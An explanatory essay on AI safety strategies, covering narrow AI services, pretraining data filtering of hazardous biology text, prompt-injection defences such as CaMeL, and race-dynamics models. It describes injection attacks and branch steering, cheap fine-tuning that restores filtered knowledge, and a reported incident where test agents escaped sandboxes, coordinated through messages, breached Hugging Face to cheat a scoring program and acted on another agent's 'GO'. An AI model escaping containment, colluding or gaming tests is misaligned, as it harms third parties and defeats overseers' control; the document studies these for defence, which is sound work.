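Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI need not be a single general agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each perform a bounded task. Some of them develop new services when no existing one can do a job, so the collection could cover almost everything people want done. In a talk that Effective Altruism published, Drexler said that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

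Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A system could translate better than any person and still do nothing but translate. It would probably need to know a lot about the world to understand what a text is about, so Drexler restricts the system's task but not its knowledge. He also expects separate services to compete with and check one another, and thinks developers can easily disrupt collusion between them. In his view, AGI agents offer no compelling value beyond what the services provide.

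Tasks that span several services are harder. Suppose a company uses one service to design a drug molecule, another to predict its side effects and a third to plan its manufacture. The first returns the most potent molecule, which the factory can't make. A system that understood all three problems might have avoided the wasted work by choosing a slightly weaker molecule that the factory could make.

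Drexler replies that real engineering already divides large design tasks into smaller ones, and that human oversight of the process adds value. The services could also send the design back and forth until it meets every requirement. But each hand-off can lose information. If eight services work in sequence and each of the seven hand-offs preserves everything important 95% of the time, the whole chain does so only 70% of the time. A person or an AI also has to keep track of the purpose, notice conflicts and reassign work. If a person does this, the delays of human approval return. If an AI does it, that AI has much of the generality that dividing the work was meant to avoid.

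Some customers also want services without clear limits, such as a system that makes money by any legal means with little supervision. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), whose author discussed the model with Drexler over several months, treats the ideas as important but many of the conclusions as doubtful.

Dividing the work among services doesn't prevent misuse either, because a malicious user can split a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary on their own. Drexler himself warns that AI services could empower bad actors and help people develop dangerous agents. He adds that the conditions for keeping the whole collection of services from behaving like an agent need more study.

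Many of today's AI services are general models instructed to do one job. This fits Drexler's distinction between task and knowledge, but the limit to one job is weak, because new instructions can make a model set up as a translator do something else.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI policy, argues that systems are highly risky when they combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that nobody should build such systems until their security can be guaranteed. A program that bids in auctions may be autonomous but can't do much else, and a Go program that can beat every human player can't run a company.

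Aguirre calls the controllable alternatives to AGI Tool AI. In his chapter on them in *Keep the Future Human*, he claims that they can provide almost everything humanity wants, and that people can probably manage them, at least in principle. The claim that they can replace AGI is very broad. It is most plausible for separate goods, such as better medicines or cheaper energy, and less plausible for work whose value comes from one system handling everything.

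The three properties also differ in how easily someone can restore them. A short scaffold can make a capable adviser autonomous, but no short program can give a Go-playing system knowledge of law. Narrowness may therefore be harder to undo than a rule that the system only gives advice. The exception is a scaffold that joins several narrow systems or lets a general model call them as tools.

### Specialists and generalists on the same work

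In mathematics, general models overtook specialists within a year. Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

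In 2025, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. It read the problems in ordinary language and worked within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model. The problems differed from the previous year's, and Gemini's preparation was partly specialised, because DeepMind had given it worked solutions and general advice on olympiad questions. Even so, developers could no longer assume that excelling at mathematics required a system built only for mathematics.

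Specialised models still seem to lead in predicting proteins' three-dimensional structure. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built for this purpose, won the field's blind test by a wide margin in 2020, and the strongest entries in 2024 still relied on AlphaFold models. Maiwald and colleagues credit specialised models with driving rapid advances in biotechnology, but they did not compare them with general ones.

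Rathi and Radford made a more direct comparison when they needed a program to mark the medical words in a text. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is high only if the program finds most of the medical words and rarely flags others. A classifier based on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812. One based on a 122-million-parameter model they designed for this task scored 0.880. Making half of the small model's training text medical left its score almost unchanged, at 0.877. The small model's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from its design, and very little from training on more medical text.

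These cases suggest that specialized models do well when the input and output have a fixed form, data in that form is plentiful, and success is easy to measure. Predicting protein structure fits this description, and training on more prose doesn't teach a model where the atoms are. Success is easy to measure in mathematics too, but people write mathematics in language, so general models can learn it from the same text as everything else. Rathi and Radford's classifier had to process a whole training collection, so a small model is attractive for the compute it saves, even if a large one could do as well.

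In a vaccine project, a structure predictor might be the best tool for one step but useless for deciding which disease to work on. Researchers can do the rest of the work themselves or use a general model that calls the predictor. In the second case, the predictor's narrowness no longer limits what the combined system can do.

### Training a broad model without hazardous text

A developer who needs a broad model can leave only the hazardous subjects out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run such a model without the developer's guardrails and fine-tune it (train it further) on text of their choice. If the model never learned the dangerous material, they have less to recover.

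Their filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology that could be relevant to weapons. A second check reduced these to a list of 6,178 terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for the terms and kept any document with fewer than two. More than 90% passed at this point.
3. A small classifier read the rest and removed those it judged hazardous. The strictest version skipped this step and removed every document that the word search had flagged.

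Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models' hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions that were related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the options.

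| Filter | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, answers rated separately | Average of four ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Word list only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last stage of training | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

On the harder version, the filtered models scored little or no better than guessing, which would get about 25%. On multiple choice, the strictest filter reduced the score from 18 points above chance to 10, so the models kept either some of the knowledge or some skill at taking tests. Scores on ordinary tests barely fell, and two of the filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one. However, none of the models was competitive with others of its size, because the team stopped training once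 the models reached 50% on the original hazard test. The results therefore don't show how much a leading model would lose from filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could relearn the removed subjects by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about those subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back.

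This protection adds only a modest financial barrier. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the greater obstacle, since the hazard benchmarks and datasets they used, which also cover other fields, cost more than $200,000 to make. But once one person has collected and shared such data, others can use it.

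Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which a search tool could provide. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly, so the model may add little, though it could still help someone who can't understand the passage. Circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, worked better, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

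Filtering training data works better for some hazards than others. Removing toxic text has not made models reliably less toxic, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness requires no precise facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Filtering would be a poor way to prevent reward hacking, because a model can discover it on its own.

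### What developers have done

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, with no loss of beneficial capabilities. An unofficial summary with the same title gives the accuracy as 33.7% before filtering and about 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the margin fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, which matches the reported 33% but is a small absolute change.

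Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies are too secretive for outsiders to know how much filtering they do. "Filtering" can also mean very different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future training runs.

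### Finer cuts and removable parts

Removing whole documents also removes useful text. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, a word-list filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, so an otherwise harmless article could stay in the data without its one hazardous sentence. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

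For Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering raised the error on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Document filtering raised it to that of a model trained with about 30 times less. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

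Another approach, designed to cope with mislabelled text, collects the hazardous knowledge in one part of the model and then deletes that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some parameters for the hazardous subject. Text labelled hazardous changed only those parameters. They switched the reserved parameters off for text labelled harmless, so the model learned to work without them. Text with an uncertain label could change any parameter, but hazardous text in this group mostly changed the reserved ones. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

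In one test, the method was used to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model retained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data with the same general performance, but training it took 6% more computing. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for a model whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. So the method removed knowledge more selectively than strict filtering, but the removal was no harder to reverse.

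*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, one for each capability. A developer could switch a module on for trusted users and off for everyone else without training two models. Anthropic says it has not tested the method on models as large as the leading ones or used it in any Claude model. It also says its evaluations measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks.

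*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but it is still only about 0.01% of the text in the original training. Adding suppression also harmed the model's performance on biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

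The methods can't be ranked across papers by these token counts because the tests differed. O'Brien and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of tokens, and they tested models with exam questions about a narrow subject. Glarou and Jaggi needed two million, and they tested how well small models predict medical prose.

### Hazardous specialists and inseparable knowledge

A narrow system can be hazardous if it specialises in a hazardous subject. Maiwald and colleagues warn that models specialised in biology could help someone design dangerous pathogens. Such a model might be neither general nor autonomous, so it would not count as a danger under Aguirre's three-part combination. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and their small size makes them easy to modify. Filtering made the protein models worse at viral tasks, but fine-tuning even the largest one on the missing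 sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing.

In biology, the same knowledge often has both good and bad uses. O'Brien and colleagues' list of suspicious terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. Their strictest filter would remove a paper on vaccine safety that used any two terms on the list. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could affect models in ways that standard benchmarks miss. School and college biology questions, for example, don't test whether a model can help a vaccine researcher.

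Better classifiers would avoid removing some of those papers, but they can't keep a fact while removing its harmful use. Anthropic says some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. A model might also infer hazardous facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

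A filtered model may therefore be good enough for the public but useless to the vaccine researcher. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public the filtered model and trusted users a complete one, which the developer could produce by training the filtered model on the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a restricted database when a trusted user needs the missing knowledge. Both reduce the number of people who can misuse the knowledge, but the developer still has to build the hazardous capability and decide who may use it.

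## Capable agents with restricted permissions

Developers can leave a model fully capable and restrict the system around it, instead of limiting what the model knows. Ordinary code then controls which tools the model may use, what data it may pass to them and which computers it can reach. This protects people even if the model behaves badly, provided that the code enforces the limits its designers intended.

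### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose someone emails an AI assistant instructions to forward all its owner's messages to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. It can work because the model receives its owner's request and the email as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that nobody knows how to make a model reliably follow instructions in one part of that text and treat the rest as data. He counts a detector that catches 99% of attacks as a failure because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

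Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a stricter principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees.

| Design | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
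| Action selector | The model picks from a few fixed actions and never sees the results | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside data | An attacker can rewrite an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An attacker can get a false document counted as an invoice |
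| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | An attacker can change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside text | An attacker can change the content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | It protects only against instructions in the user's own message |

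### One request from start to finish

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, is a code-then-execute system with an added permission check. For example, a user might ask it to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and say that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

1. The planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
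2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns the document's name and an address. It can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these labels capabilities, a term from computer security. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
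5. Before the email goes out, a policy written in code examines the action, the values and their labels, and allows or denies it. If Bob's address is on the user's trusted list, the system sends the document. If it isn't, the system can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes. If the attacker adds a command to delete the user's files, it has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. If the attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, the program still runs as planned, so separating the two models doesn't help. The policy stops this attack because the new address isn't trusted. But if the attacker replaces the document's name with the name of another file Bob is allowed to read, every check passes and Bob gets the wrong file.

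The system asks for human approval only when the policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, which requires much less attention than approving every action. But someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and says he has trouble with such rules himself. If the policies are too strict, people would also start approving requests without reading them again.

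### How much work still gets done

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving email, calendars, messaging, banking and travel, with attacks hidden in the data. In *AgentSys* (2026), an undefended agent built on GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of the tasks without attacks, and 30.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0% of the tasks. In a separate test in *SecureClaw* (2026), an agent with CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL also needs more computation. With GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

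Losing half the completed tasks is a very large alignment tax, but GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and CaMeL needs a planner that writes good programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The alignment tax seems to shrink as models improve, although these tests used a different benchmark and several agents working together.

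Most of the remaining failures happened because the planner has to finish its program before it receives any data. Sometimes the need for another step becomes clear only after the first result, and CaMeL can't add one. In other cases, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as normal. Running the same task again won't reliably fix this, because the planner has no more information on the second attempt.

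The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner must prepare for windows and messages it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose planner wrote programs with many alternative branches. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

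Several later systems lose less capability. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, because its agent can look at each result before choosing the next action. It did let a few attacks through. AgentSys completed slightly more tasks than an agent with no defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports near-perfect security for RANDORI, which completes about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Most of these results come from developers testing their own systems, so independent tests would be valuable, especially with attackers who know how the defence works.

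AgentDojo may also have become too easy a test to show which defence is best. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for groups of agents, none of 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without CaMeL. They warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program. This property, called control-flow integrity, comes from the system's design, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. It still depends on the interpreter working correctly, and researchers have found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track which values came from untrusted text.

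The policies protect the values inside each step. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against CaMeL with its policies switched off. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies, and only 0.2% of attacks succeeded. The difference probably comes from the choice of attacks, since many of AgentDojo's attacks need an extra action, which the fixed program blocks even without policies.

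An attacker can also influence which of the program's existing branches runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a planner might include a step that closes cookie notices, and an attacker could disguise an advertisement as such a notice. The agent then clicks on the advertisement and opens the attacker's website while still following its program. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same click might log in, delete data or open a malicious page, depending on where it lands.

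Some requests remove the distinction between instructions and data. One test in *The LLMbda Calculus* asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, and an attacker exploited this when the policies were off. A similar problem arises when a user asks an agent to pay whatever a document says is owed. If an attacker has changed the document, the agent does what the attacker wants by obeying the user.

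The guarantee also doesn't carry over from one agent to a group. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applications to be sent to a coworker. One agent fetched the applications, and a coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. When the applications contained a hidden instruction, the messaging agent also sent the applicants' data to an outsider, even though CaMeL protected all three agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, no attack succeeded against the new version, which completed only slightly fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL.

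### When the planner is the problem

All these designs assume that the planning model is trying to do what the user asked. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, but the planner learned during training that changing the tests is the easiest way to earn a reward, so it plans to do that. The interpreter correctly establishes that no outsider influenced the plan and carries it out. The program now passes its tests but is still broken, even though CaMeL's guarantee held.

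A policy applies to an action regardless of where the idea for it came from, so a policy could forbid changes to test files. But the designer has to anticipate each harmful action and describe it in terms the interpreter can check. A guardrail like the one proposed for Scientist AI would instead estimate the harm from each action, which requires a good predictor as well as good rules.

Permission rules get harder to write as the work becomes more open-ended. A scheduling assistant may need only to read one calendar and send invitations, so a short list of permissions covers its job. A software agent has to install packages and run programs it has just written. An agent allowed to run any program can do everything those programs can do on that computer. A list of approved tools therefore provides little protection if one of them is a command line.

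Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. Such agents are less general, even if the underlying model is not. Developers who need an agent for open-ended work usually put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can do almost anything without affecting the outside world, as long as it can't get out.

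### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In a separate review, METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation to prevent harm.

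| Intended limit | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in these tests could not reach the internet | They reached it through an internal service that supplied software packages | It removed that service from the sandbox environment and barred high-risk work from direct or indirect internet access, apart from a restricted cache of web pages |
| Agents on separate tasks could not communicate | About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | It removed the shared login and began training models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
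| The sandbox separated an agent from the machine running it | Some agents gained control of that machine | It required stronger sandboxes and added a second, independent layer of network isolation |

About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19, the day the company's security monitoring raised the alarm that led to the discovery.

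There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report describes agents leaving each other messages from mid-May and reaching the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised against stopping it. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the package service offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on July 7, but agents had found another way out by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises these events as OpenAI missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

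No outsider had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so they could cheat it. The check that the agents worried about was not in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

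A defence against prompt injection would not have prevented this behaviour from starting, but it might have slowed its spread. One agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent sent the message "GO", which it took as authorisation. In a system like CaMeL, that message would have been treated as data and could not have added a step to the plan. However, an agent that must finish its plan before examining its target would probably do badly at a test like ExploitGym.

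### Bad implementation and bad design

Some of the limits failed because OpenAI implemented them badly. Agents with unrelated tasks did not need to share a package service, and METR understands that the service was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Giving each agent a separate copy would have prevented them from communicating through it. OpenAI also had monitors that could read the agents' written reasoning without making the test easier or harder, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

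The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through another system that did. The rule against direct access didn't cover this, so it could not have isolated the agents however well OpenAI enforced it.

The previously unknown flaws in the package service are harder to classify. Each was an ordinary software error that somebody could fix, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox before relying on it. But agents got past the repaired version within days, so it is a poor idea to contain models that are good at finding flaws with a barrier that depends on one complicated service having no undiscovered ones. Running many agents makes this worse, and METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 86%, and that agent could then tell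 the others.

OpenAI now uses several layers of protection and assumes that any one may fail. If three barriers fail independently, each once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if all three depend on the same service, a single flaw in it can defeat them all, and they may fail together as often as once in a hundred. OpenAI has therefore put network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, and tries to prevent agents from changing either. Its staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. METR's investigation did not cover these remedies.

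Stricter isolation also limits what the agents can do. OpenAI had connected them to the package service because some of their work required extra software. Other research needed web pages, and under the new rules OpenAI still lets some research agents fetch live ones, case by case. Each exception makes an agent more useful but also gives it another connection through which it might escape.

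## Whether developers would use the safer method

A developer that isolates its agents strictly may lose customers to one that doesn't. Any safer method that performs worse creates the same pressure. A developer may agree that the method is good enough for the public and still reject it, because the developer keeps all the extra revenue from the hazardous method and bears only part of the harm.

### A game with two developers

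Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If both use the same method, each gets 50. If only one uses the hazardous method, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30. Each developer that uses the hazardous method also causes both developers an expected loss of 15 each, for example because an accident makes customers distrust the whole industry.

| Choices | Payoffs if a lone hazardous developer takes 70 | Payoffs if it takes 60 |
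|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 each | 50 each |
| One hazardous, one safe | 55 for the hazardous developer, 15 for the safe one | 45 for the hazardous developer, 25 for the safe one |
| Both hazardous | 20 each | 20 each |

With the 70–30 split, a developer whose rival uses the safer method gets 50 by also using it and 55 by switching to the hazardous one. If the rival uses the hazardous method, the developer gets 15 by staying with the safer method and 20 by switching. Switching gains the developer 5 either way, so both switch and end up with 20 each, instead of the 50 each they would get if both used the safer method.

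With a 60–40 split, the safe method yields 50 rather than 45, or 25 rather than 20, depending on what the rival does. It now yields 5 more in either case, so both developers choose it.

A developer who switches to the hazardous method gains market share but takes on 15 points of expected losses. Switching gains 20 points of share if the market would then split 70–30, and 10 points if it would split 60–40, so it is worthwhile only when the split is more uneven than 65–35. Developers could therefore prefer a less capable safer method, as long as using it loses them less market share than the damage they would expect to suffer from the hazardous one. A modest technical improvement that moves the split from 70–30 to 60–40 could change what the whole industry does.

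This result depends on several assumptions. The market has a fixed size, so a developer who uses the hazardous method can gain customers only by taking them from its rival. The developers choose once, at the same time. If they chose repeatedly and could see each other's methods, each might keep using the safer method even at 70–30, for fear of retaliation. The game also leaves out harm to everyone else, which is the public's main concern.

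The most doubtful assumption is that both developers estimate their own expected loss at 15. A developer that estimates it at 8 would choose the hazardous method even with a 60–40 split. Developers disagree widely about the risks, and the one that thinks the risks are smallest has the most reason to use the hazardous method.

### The number of competitors and what they know

In the game, a developer can only be safe or hazardous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and gives it a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

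Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such gain is worth *s* × *e*. Its chance of winning and then causing a disaster rises by ε/*n*. These balance at

*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

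| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

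Information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. A team that learns it is weak lowers its safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind lowers its safety to stay ahead. Teams without this information have neither reason to do so. Reducing enmity to *e* = 0.5 also lowers the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

A high μ means that developers gain little from cutting corners compared with differences in skill. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks helps little, which amounts to moving the split from 70–30 towards 60–40.

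Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The modeled chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A common rule that slows all three companies would cut their risk to 6%. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that three companies would race at an assumed speed. The results illustrate how these incentives combine, but they are not estimates of the real risk.

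Gan also finds that companies would slow down if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. This is compatible with the earlier model because the information is different. Armstrong's teams learn how far ahead a rival is but don't catch up, while Gan's companies get the rival's discoveries, so nobody can pull ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it reaches foreign competitors.

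Both models assume that people weigh risks according to the formulas. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also added to the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

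The researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Their exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, or when they were behind. If developers behave the same way, warning them about the danger may do less for safety than reassuring them about their rivals. However, the experiment kept the speed advantage fixed, so it did not test whether a smaller advantage would make people choose safety. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas losses are shared in the two models.

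### Risk compensation

Developers who adopt the safer method may respond by doing hazardous work more often, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose a laboratory runs ten experiments a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident. A guardrail cuts the chance to 0.5%, and the managers start approving 30 experiments a year. The expected number of accidents rises from 0.10 to 0.15 a year, even though each experiment is half as likely to cause one.

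Cyclists who wear helmets may take more risks, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for exploring AI competition, argues that competition can make this tendency to take more risks when protected much stronger. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance, so companies can push performance further to beat their rivals, and the added risk can cancel the whole benefit. The group thinks a breakthrough that increases the total risk is possible but very unlikely.

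Risk compensation stops when a company can't push performance any further. Careless companies may already be at that limit, in which case any safety improvement makes them safer. More careful companies have been holding back, and a small safety improvement might lead them to push performance further.

In Gan's model, companies cancel only part of the safety gain by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 63% at the companies' original speed. They then speed up, which raises it to 66%. The safer method is still worth having, but an evaluation that measured its hazard at the old speed would overstate the benefit by about a third.

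The Hugging Face incident may be a real example. OpenAI switched off some of its agents' usual safeguards, which it might not have done if it had trusted its sandboxes less.

### When the safer method is also more useful

The alignment tax can be negative, meaning that the safer method is also the more useful one. In that case, a developer that chose the hazardous method would lose customers on top of the expected losses, so competition would favour safety.

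There is some evidence for this. Training on human feedback makes models less likely to give dangerous instructions and much easier to use than base models, and the ease of use is probably the main reason companies adopted it. MONA's better programs and the lower rate of serious harm when a classifier approved an agent's commands are further evidence, although neither comparison was conclusive.

These comparisons can make the safer method look more competitive than it is, because a developer could also use the same training without the safety restrictions. Suppose a base model is worth 100 to customers. Training on human feedback raises that to 130, even though refusing dangerous requests takes away 5. Relative to the base model, the tax is −30. But a rival that uses the same training without the refusals has a model worth 135, so the tax that matters in the adoption game is 5.

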